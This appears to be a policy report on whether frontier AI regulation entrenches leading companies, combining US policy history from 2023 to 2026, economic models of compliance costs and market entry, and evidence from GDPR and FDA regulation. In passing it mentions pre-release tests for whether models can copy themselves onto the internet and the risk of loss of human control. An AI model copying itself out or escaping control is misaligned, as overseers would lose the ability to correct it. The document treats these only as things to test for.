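# Does regulating frontier AI threaten competition? Objections from concentrated power and objections from lack of need

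## What are the two objections to regulating frontier AI?

Since 2023, politicians, companies and researchers, mainly in the United States, have argued over whether the most advanced AI systems need rules of their own. Opponents raise two objections. The first is that rules would entrench the leading companies and concentrate power. The second is that rules would do little good, because the danger is small, existing law is enough, or the rules would not work. The same person often raises both in one speech, but they rest on different facts, so evidence that settles one may not bear on the other.

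### Frontier models and the kinds of rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because these models and companies change, a law needs a way to define which ones it covers. Laws usually do this with a coverage threshold, which is a level of training computation, training cost or company revenue below which the rule does not apply.

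Most frontier companies keep their models on servers they control and sell access to them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies. Rules that depend on monitoring or recall are therefore harder to apply to open-weight models.

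The lightest kind of rule requires only disclosure. A developer must publish its safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, but it may release what it likes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws of this kind. Anthropic supported both, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Pre-deployment testing goes further by requiring developers to put a model through safety tests before release. Some versions also let the government block a model that fails. Amodei's essay proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a computation threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then stop or reverse a release.

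Licensing is the heaviest of these forms of regulation. It forbids a company to build or release certain models without government permission. If the government does nothing, a company can still release its model under a system of testing with a veto, but not under licensing. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, describes a licence as "an act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024).

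Liability does not fit on this scale because it applies after the harm is done. People harmed by a model can sue its maker, and the prospect of damages gives the maker a reason to take care. The burden on the maker depends on the size of the damages and how easily people can sue.

### From a call for licences to the proposals of 2026

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke the safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they can copy themselves out onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google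 and the few others in the lead, and spare start-ups and open-source projects as far as possible. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day did not need a licensing agency but that far more powerful ones would. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) judged that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks".

Congress created no such agency, and by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The states passed disclosure laws. In June 2026 Amodei argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, had made the danger plain and that disclosure was no longer enough. In July a bipartisan group in the House proposed the FRONTIER Act, which included audits, incident reports and heavier duties for larger developers, according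 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). President Trump preferred a voluntary route. In an accord of 29 September, the companies accepted safety standards and independent audits without any legal duty, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law, including speed limits on AI systems that improve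 themselves. Federal legislation had largely stalled by then, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but the Democrats, whose leaders want a bill, take over both chambers in January 2027.

### What each objection claims

The objection from concentration uses three terms from economics and political science. Incumbents are companies already established in a market, here mainly the leading AI laboratories. A barrier to entry is a cost or restriction that a new competitor must overcome, such as the price of training a frontier model, and a legal duty can also be one. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards a special interest, usually the regulated industry.

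Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, told senators that under regulatory capture a government appears to act, nothing really happens, and the burden is so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Industries can also capture a regulator to loosen its rules. Wheeler saw both at the FCC. Broadcast licences kept competitors off the airwaves, while pressure from broadcasters gradually weakened the duties that came with the licences, such as fairness and a diversity of voices.

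The objection from concentration is that a rule would strengthen incumbents or concentrate economic or political power, whether or not AI is dangerous. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, makes this objection when he accuses Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

The objection from lack of need is the claim that a rule would bring little benefit. It takes three forms.

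- **The danger is small.** Serious harm is unlikely, minor or far off. Wheeler took this view of one danger in 2024, setting a "hypothetical apocalypse" against the fraud and discrimination that AI already made easier.
- **Existing law is enough.** Fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put it this way: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The remark shows that old laws apply to AI, which is less than showing that they cover every harm AI might do.
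- **The rule would not work.** Amodei, who now wants binding rules, had this worry about the laws that people proposed in 2023 and 2024. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

Some common complaints fit neither objection. Sacks also warns that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval while China pressed ahead. This complaint is about delay, and it would stand even if the rule hurt every American company equally and worked as intended.

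### Four possible positions

A person can hold either objection, both or neither, and the dispute has supplied someone for each position.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts the objection from concentrated power but rejects the one from lack of need. Karpf wants regulation and calls the present race among a few unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The dispute is over who should write the regulation, because Amodei's company is winning that race and Karpf does not want the winner to set the pace for everyone else. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar position. Noah criticizes Trump for saying that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

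Christina Montgomery of IBM took nearly the opposite position at the 2023 hearing. She saw no need for a new agency because existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and her view did not depend on any harm to competition. Her objection was mild, since she wanted rules for the riskiest uses of AI and later in the hearing agreed with Senator Cory Booker that Congress might one day need a specialised agency.

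Wheeler rejects licensing on both grounds. He argues that it would enrich the companies that held licences, and that it would fail to control the technology because anyone could keep using open-weight models without permission, much as pirate radio stations broadcast without a licence. But in the same Brookings article, he calls for standards of behaviour for all AI developers and a new federal agency to enforce them. Each objection applies to a particular rule, so someone who raises both against licensing may not raise them against another form of regulation.

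Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, rejects both. Kahn grants that large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is loose because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier model costs to train. The figure of 3,000 also means little unless we know how many restaurants there would be under lighter rules. People who reject the objection from concentration usually argue as Kahn does, granting that a rule favours large firms somewhat but denying that the effect is big enough to matter.

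The two objections also call for different answers. New evidence of danger should sway someone who thinks the danger is small, and a higher coverage threshold, which would exempt more companies, should reassure someone who fears a cartel, but neither addresses the other's concern. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Taken at face value, his objection is only about concentrated power.

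### A simple accounting

A short formula shows which quantities the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm from frontier AI in a given year and *D* the cost of that harm in dollars, so that *pD* is the expected yearly harm. Let *s* be the share of it that existing law already prevents, and *e* the share of the rest that a new rule would prevent. The rule has two costs: *C*, the cost of compliance (which can include the cost of delay), and *L*, the loss from weaker competition in the form of higher prices, less choice and slower improvement. Then:

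net benefit = *e*(1 − *s*)*pD* − *C* − *L*

The objection from concentration raises *L*. The three forms of the objection from lack of need affect the other side of the calculation: a smaller danger lowers *pD*, sufficient law raises *s*, and a rule that works badly lowers *e*. The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | *pD* | *s* | *e* | *C* | *L* | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
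| Starting case | $10bn | 0.5 | 0.2 | $0.1bn | $0.6bn | +$0.3bn |
| Greater loss of competition | $10bn | 0.5 | 0.2 | $0.1bn | $1.2bn | −$0.3bn |
| Less effective rule | $10bn | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.1bn | $0.6bn | −$0.2bn |

In the starting case, existing law prevents half of the $10 billion in annual harm, and the rule prevents a fifth of the remaining $5 billion. The rule's benefit is $1 billion a year, or $0.3 billion after costs. Doubling *L* would make the costs exceed the benefit, even though the rule would prevent as much harm as before. Halving *e* would also make the costs exceed the benefit, with no further damage to competition. So either objection alone can be enough to defeat a rule.

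If the expected harm were $100 billion a year, however, the same rule would prevent $10 billion of it, and the net benefit would be $8.7 billion even with the higher loss from reduced competition. Someone who thinks the danger is very large can therefore fully accept the objection from concentrated power and still support the rule.

Either objection can be true without the other, but a single choice in designing a rule can change both *L* and *e*. Raising the coverage threshold exempts small companies and so lowers *L*. It may also lower *e*, since dangerous models could fall below the threshold. Altman told senators in 2023 that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model".

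*L* can also be negative. If a rule burdens only the leading companies, their smaller rivals gain ground, and the stronger competition is a further benefit. Kahn reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic aims for this in its proposals. If *L* is −$0.2 billion, the net benefit in the starting case rises to $1.1 billion. Whether a given law strengthens competition depends on its terms.

Political power is harder to include in the sum because it has no obvious price. In 2023 Marcus feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies shape what people believe, and wanted a regulator. In 2026 Sacks called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and opposed one. Both were worried about concentrated power, which is missing from *L* if *L* covers only prices and products. Someone who shares that worry might reject a rule with a positive net benefit in dollars if it would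 concentrate power, or accept one with a negative net benefit if power would be more concentrated without it.

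## How can a safety rule protect the largest companies?

A rule that costs every company money can still leave some of them richer. Economists explained how in the 1980s while studying antitrust cases, and the economic part of the objection from concentrated power rests on their reasoning.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company may do better to raise its competitors' costs than to cut its own prices until they go under, because it loses money while it waits for them to fail. Competitors with higher costs sell less, the price rises, and the company profits at once, even if nobody leaves the market. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a case in which the aluminium maker Alcoa allegedly signed contracts in 1914 with electric utilities to withhold power from rival producers. Alcoa took no electricity from these utilities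 itself.

A company can gain from a cost it also bears. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a wage agreement that covered the whole coal industry. The higher wages hurt small mining companies, which relied on labour, more than the dominant ones, which relied on machines.

A safety rule benefits a large company if it raises the market price by more than it raises the company's average cost. Suppose a leading company sells 100 units at $10 each, and each costs it $7, for a profit of $300. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals cut back so far that the price reaches $12, the leader makes $4 a unit, or $400 on 100 units. If the price reaches only $10.50, the leader makes $250 and would have been better off without the rule. The price rises further when customers have few alternatives.

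In *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1986) listed lobbying for regulation among the ways a company can raise its rivals' costs. They also found that the whole industry, including those rivals, can profit from a costly rule at its customers' expense if the price rises enough.

These papers deal mainly with costs that grow with each unit sold, but much of the cost of safety testing and reporting is fixed, meaning it does not depend on sales. A fixed cost does not change the price a company would choose, but it can drive the company out of business. When one company leaves, the others share its customers and compete less fiercely. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a company can therefore profit from a rise in everyone's fixed costs, even if its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more, provided that it survives and a rival does not. This is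 true whether a company lobbied for the cost or a legislature imposed it for good reasons.

### Fixed costs and delay

A developer that must write a safety plan, hire an outside evaluator and report incidents pays roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A $50 million bill is 1% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, and half of revenue for one that brings in $100 million.

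Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turns a 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. The size of that drop depends on how much of its revenue the start-up already spent on compliance. For the margin to fall by 20 percentage points, the share must have been 10%. If it had been 1%, tripling the costs would have lowered the margin by only 2 points.

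AI may reduce this burden. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some rules should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, partly because large firms bear the cost more easily today. The burden also depends on whom the rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of rules on models argue that these put the burden on developers and leave users free. Many small companies build products on models trained by others, so a rule on models would spare them a cost that a rule on uses might impose.

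Delay works much like a fixed cost. A company with models already on sale keeps earning while officials test its next one. A start-up whose only model is being tested earns nothing from it but still has to pay its staff and rent its chips. If it spends $5 million a month, a 30-day wait costs it $5 million and a 90-day wait $15 million. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked developers to submit models for testing for 30 days before general release, and lobbying had reportedly reduced this from 90, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Compliance was voluntary, so a start-up short of cash could decline.

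### Permission that the government can refuse

If the government can block a model's release, a new company has to persuade investors to pay for a model that it may never be allowed to sell. An established company runs the same risk, but it has income from other products, and it probably has more lawyers and better contacts at the regulator.

Officials who can refuse permission can also favour some companies over others. After Altman's 2023 testimony, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity raised this concern in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, asking whether Tusk, a conservative search engine, would get a licence for its chatbot. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the detailed version of the testing plan in Amodei's essay, lists possible safeguards. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it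 could act only on specified violations, perhaps only by going to court. These limits would make favouritism harder, but they would not reassure an investor who fears that even an impartial agency might refuse permission.

In June 2026 the US government used its discretion against a leading AI company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic announced three days later that the Commerce Department had ordered it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order briefly forced both models offline. The order was an export control, and a licensing agency might behave differently. But officials who worry about dangerous capabilities will look first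 at the most capable models, which usually belong to the largest companies.

### Liability for open-weight models

A law that makes all developers pay on the same terms for harm done with their models can still burden open-weight developers more, because they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filters that come with it and train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

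Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, call the result "asymmetric compliance burdens". Their second example is a duty to ensure that a model's output carries a hidden mark identifying it as AI-generated. Such marks do not survive when users modify the model, so an open-weight developer might be unable to comply however much it spent. A summary of their work in AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* concludes that the two duties together would amount to a "de facto ban" on open models.

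A ban would also affect companies that don't train models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open weights let developers with limited resources study existing systems and build on them. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), said that open weights probably increase competition among applications, but that it was unclear whether they do so among the companies that train the models. Some large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, have also released open-weight models. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, suggests that the best hope for open-source AI may be a single "rogue" giant that gives models away to weaken its rivals. If liability deterred that giant, the small companies that use its models would lose their supplier.

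But open-weight models are harder to make safe because nobody can undo their release, and that is also why safety rules burden their developers more. Exempting those developers would protect competition, and it would also weaken their incentive to take care before a release.

### Standards written around one company's practice

Legislators who know little about a new technology tend to ask the companies that make it for advice. If the law then requires what a leading company already does, that company complies almost for free while its rivals have to change how they work. Salop and Scheffman noted in 1983 that a compulsory product standard could shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* warns of "guardrails that double as moats", the same complaint applied to AI.

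Anthropic proposes that developers publish a safety framework, a system card for each major new model, and a risk report every six months. It already publishes all three kinds of document. Azoulay and colleagues count safety and governance procedures among six assets that can protect established AI companies, along with computing power and private training data. A law requiring these documents could turn an advantage Anthropic already has into a condition for competing.

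However, the proposal would apply only to very large developers, so the rivals it would burden are companies such as OpenAI and Google, which already publish similar material. The leading companies also disagree about what the law should require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published its plan eight days earlier, and that the outside evaluator in that plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block one. A standard copied from one leading company may hurt another more than it hurts any start-up.

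*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends that rules give an advantage only to companies with higher safety standards, not to those with "more resources and better attorneys". One way to do this is to specify a result, for example that a model must not help users make a biological weapon, and let each company choose how to achieve it. A small company might find a cheaper method than the leader's. The drawback is that somebody must be able to test for the result.

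### How many companies a market supports

The Cournot model, a standard model in economics, shows when a compliance cost drives companies out of a market. Suppose several companies sell the same product, and the price is *P* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total amount sold, *a* is the price at which nobody buys, and *b* is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Each unit costs *c* to supply. Each company also pays *K* to enter the market, mainly to train an AI model, and *F* to comply with the rule.

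Take a company that sells *q* units while its competitors together sell *R*. Its profit is

[*a* − *b*(*q* + *R*) − *c*]*q* − *K* − *F*

and is highest when *a* − *c* − *bR* − 2*bq* = 0. If there are *n* identical companies, then *R* = (*n* − 1)*q*, and so each sells

*q* = (*a* − *c*)/[*b*(*n* + 1)]

The price is then above *c* by (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplying this margin by *q* gives each company's profit before fixed costs, (*a* − *c*)²/[*b*(*n* + 1)²]. Companies keep entering until this only just covers *K* + *F*:

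(*a* − *c*)²/[*b*(*n* + 1)²] = *K* + *F*

*n* = (*a* − *c*)/√[*b*(*K* + *F*)] − 1

The result has to be rounded down, because the last company to enter must cover its costs and one more could not.

The quantity (*a* − *c*)²/*b* measures the size of the market in dollars. It is four times what a monopolist would earn before fixed costs. The table compares a frontier market with a small one, such as models for a single profession. The figures are illustrative and cover the life of one generation of models.

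| Market | Size, (*a* − *c*)²/*b* | *K* | *F* | *n* before rounding | Companies | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, no rule | $100bn | $3.5bn | $0 | 4.35 | 4 | $500m |
| Frontier, with rule | $100bn | $3.5bn | $50m | 4.31 | 4 | $450m |
| Small, no rule | $1bn | $20m | $0 | 6.07 | 6 | $0.4m |
| Small, with rule | $1bn | $20m | $50m | 2.78 | 2 | $41m |
| Small, exempt | $1bn | $20m | $0 | 6.07 | 6 | $0.4m |

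The effect depends on the size of the compliance cost, *F*, relative to the cost of entry, *K*. At the frontier, compliance adds 1.4% to the cost of entry, and all four companies stay. In the small market, it multiplies the cost of entry by three and a half, and four of the six companies leave, though an exemption brings them back.

The two survivors pay the full $50 million each and still earn about a hundred times what they earned before, a small example of Hviid and Olczak's result. The extra earnings come from their customers, who are worse off by about $145 million as the gap between price and cost more than doubles and sales fall by 22%.

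The loss to society is smaller, about $65 million before counting any harm the rule prevents, because the companies' combined profits rise by about $80 million. Profits rise partly because four companies no longer spend $20 million each on competing models. Lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business show that free entry in this kind of market attracts more companies than would be best for society, because a newcomer gets many of its sales by taking customers from the others. With the small market's figures, three companies would be best. The fall in the number of companies is therefore not enough to measure the damage.

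At the frontier, a cheap rule doesn't benefit the leading companies. All four stay in the market until the cost of complying, *F*, passes $500 million. At $510 million, one has to leave, and the other three earn about $2.2 billion each, up from $500 million without the rule. A leader hoping to profit from regulation in this market would want it to be very expensive, and would have to be sure that it could stay in the market itself.

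### When a rule helps challengers

By Salop and Scheffman's test, a rule that raises only the leader's costs hurts the leader. In the same model, with *a* − *c* = $30 and *b* = $1 per unit, two companies each sell 10 units and make a profit of $100. Suppose a rule adds $3 per unit to the leader's costs, for example by requiring it to monitor every request to its AI model, but exempts the challenger. The leader's sales fall to 8 units and its profit to $64, while the challenger's sales rise to 11 units and its profit to $121.

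A fixed cost imposed only on a leading company does not help its rivals unless it drives that company out of the market. If one frontier company has to pay $50 million for reports, its profit falls, but its prices and sales stay the same. A disclosure law that covers only the leaders therefore has little effect on competition. Challengers do benefit from rules that slow the leaders down or whose cost to the leaders rises with use.

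A rule that delays only the leaders' releases can help challengers catch up. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If the leaders alone had to wait 90 days before each release, challengers could close between a quarter and a half of that gap among released models. A 30-day wait could let them close between a twelfth and a sixth. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a leader can use an unreleased model in its own research. Some challengers also train their models on the output of the leaders' released ones, so they would have to wait too.

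An exemption helps challengers only if customers see their products as a reasonable substitute for the leader's and the challengers have enough chips and money to serve the customers they win.

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that Anthropic wants a market that companies need permission to enter, and that this requirement would bind law-abiding American companies while open-weight models spread beyond its reach. The second complaint partly weakens the first, because approved companies cannot raise their prices much if customers can easily switch to models outside the requirement. The requirement would protect those companies mainly where customers insist on an approved supplier, as a bank or a government department might.

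### What the model leaves out

In the entry model every company sells the same thing, whereas AI companies compete largely on quality. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and both can invest in safety and performance. In this model, a weak safety standard that covers only the specialist can make the product less safe. A stronger standard that covers both can leave both better off than no regulation, because it commits each to a level of safety that the other can count on. Companies can therefore recover the cost of a rule if it improves the product, whereas in the entry model the rule only adds costs.

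**Trust** could have a similar effect. A hospital may hesitate to buy from a start-up it has never heard of, and an official test gives the start-up a way to prove itself. In the entry model, this would raise *a*, the most that anyone will pay. If the gap between *a* and *c* grew by 6%, the small market would support a third company despite the rule. The gap would have to grow by more than 85% for the market to support six companies again, so trust alone is unlikely to undo the damage to competition.

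**Product differentiation** means that companies sell different things to different customers. A company that makes a model for patent lawyers may have no close competitor, so it can charge more and survive a compliance cost that would bankrupt one of six identical companies. But if the cost does force it to close, its customers may have no alternative supplier.

The model also leaves out **companies that stay just below a threshold**. Suppose a rule costs $50 million and applies once a company's revenue passes a certain level. A company just under that level will turn down an expansion that would add $40 million in profit. Americans for Prosperity raised this objection to licensing in 2023, saying a promising start-up would have no incentive to grow. The exemption that keeps six companies in the small market may therefore also keep them small, which benefits the leaders. The effect should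 be weaker for a start-up that intends to compete at the frontier, since it has to find $3.5 billion anyway. It is strongest for companies that would cross the threshold while still far from the frontier. Legislators can reduce it by raising the threshold or by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

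## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated?

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes a recurring sequence, from the printing press to ChatGPT, of wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench incumbents. Economists have tested whether regulation entrenched incumbents in several industries. The answer depends a good deal on whether a rule restricted who could enter a market or only raised the cost of operating in it, and on whether small firms were exempt. Most of the studies don't assess the benefits the rule was meant to provide, so they can show harm to competition but not whether the benefits outweighed it.

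| Case | Effect on entry | Small firms exempt? | Did the studies measure the rule's benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection, from 2018 | Added costs and legal risk | Only from some record-keeping | In part, for apps |
| US drug approval, after 1962 | No new drug without permission | No | In one study of three |
| US medical devices, from 1976 | Permission needed for riskier types | No | Yes, as injuries and deaths |
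| US airlines, 1938 to 1978 | Permission needed to fly major routes | Yes, if they flew small aircraft | Only fares and service |
| French labour law | Added costs from 50 employees | Yes, below 50 employees | No |

### European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies anywhere collect, share and use the personal data of people in the European Union, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. It doesn't require anyone to get permission to start a business, so it could harm competition only through costs and legal risk.

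The most detailed evidence on concentration is about the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience statistics, video and similar services. Under the GDPR, each of these vendors became a possible legal problem for the websites that used it. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 leading websites 14 times between May and December 2018, with a browser that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site loaded. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

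Websites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. A common index of concentration adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose by 17% for all web vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index fell by 6%. The law seems to have helped those two companies gain on everyone else, rather than helping large vendors in general.

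The figures for advertising imply that the two leading vendors gained share even though they lost about 12% of their connections to websites, because the other vendors lost about 27%. Johnson and colleagues had no data on vendors' prices, so it is unclear whether the leaders made more money.

Most of the change had also disappeared by the end of 2018, when the overall index was back where it started, though the advertising index was still 6% higher. Websites may have adapted to the law, or they may have stopped worrying about it, since regulators imposed no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020. If they stopped worrying, a well-enforced law would have had a more lasting effect. The study cannot show which explanation is right because the GDPR also covers foreign websites with European visitors, which left no comparable sites to serve as a control group. The sudden drop in the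 first week is the most convincing result, because little else is likely to have changed in those few days.

The evidence on mobile apps is more dramatic but less reliable. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third in the year after its peak in late 2017, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%. The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3%. The loss of new apps probably mattered more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run benefit to consumers fell by 32%, using a model of user choice that treats the missing apps as a random selection.

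Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, suggest that Google's own removal of outdated apps may explain the departures. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it began its first big removal of outdated ones. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its total after the GDPR took effect, much as it had before. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps by European developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. These similar rates could mean that the law also affected developers outside the EU, as Janßen and colleagues infer, or that something else caused the departures.

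Google's clean-up explains less of the shortage of new apps, since entry roughly halved on Apple's store too. The decline began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, which could mean that developers anticipated the law or that the market was filling up. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but 47% is best read as an upper estimate of its effect.

This is the only GDPR study here that also looks at privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% before GDPR to about 44% after. Part of that fall continued an earlier trend, and the researchers did not estimate the fall's monetary value.

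Start-ups also had more trouble raising money. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared European technology companies with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, European companies made fewer deals and raised less, and the newest companies suffered most. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison. They measured how much more investment changed in European industries that rely heavily on data than in those that do not, then subtracted the same difference for the United States. By this measure, deals with American investors and no European partner fell by 19% in the data-reliant industries. Distant investors presumably find it harder to judge a start-up's legal risk.

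### Drug and device approval

American drug laws are closer to what people propose for AI, because they apply to a product before its release. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit a new drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a safety review, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA had rejected it. This was pre-deployment testing with a veto. In 1962 Congress required proof that a drug works, gave the FDA control over human trials, and replaced automatic approval with licensing, which meant a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

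The number of new drugs introduced by American companies then fell from 233 between 1957 and 1961 to 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used figures from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to demand. He projected the result forward and attributed the whole shortfall to the new law. He also concluded from experts' ratings that the law had not mainly kept useless drugs off the market, because ineffective drugs made up less than a tenth of new drugs both before and after it. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he estimated that the net cost to consumers was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on every prescription.

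The weak point is the claim that the law caused the shortfall. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) points out that Peltzman's model leaves out the supply of new ideas, so its estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Chemists may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, and an FDA commissioner noted that approvals were also falling in England, France and Germany. Better science had made safety tests more elaborate, and companies might have run many of them even without the law. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, had helped bring about the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told senators that after thalidomide, doctors and drug companies were so wary that new drugs would have declined even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

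The last explanation is a problem for almost any study of safety law, because legislators tend to act after a disaster, and the disaster itself also changes how companies and customers behave.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) compared American companies with British ones, which faced the same science and the same scare under a different regulatory system. This let Thomas estimate the FDA's effect on companies of different sizes, measured by their research budgets. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest lost only a little, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. This is the clearest real case of the mechanism Salop and Scheffman described, in which a company profits from a cost that it also bears. Thomas's estimates cover companies' research and sales, but not patients' health.

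Medical devices allow a better test because the FDA has changed the rules for some types and not others. It sorts devices into three classes. Makers of the riskiest devices must run clinical trials, and approval costs $75 million on average. Makers of devices in the middle class must show that their device is similar to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million and a delay of ten months. Makers of devices in the lowest class only have to register. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

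When the FDA moved medical devices from its most regulated class to the middle one, about ten times as many newcomers entered the market, and patent filings tripled. When devices moved from the middle class to the least regulated one, the number of newcomers tripled and the price of medical procedures that used the devices fell by 25%. Small companies with little experience of the FDA increased their patenting most, as one would expect if the approval process had been holding them back.

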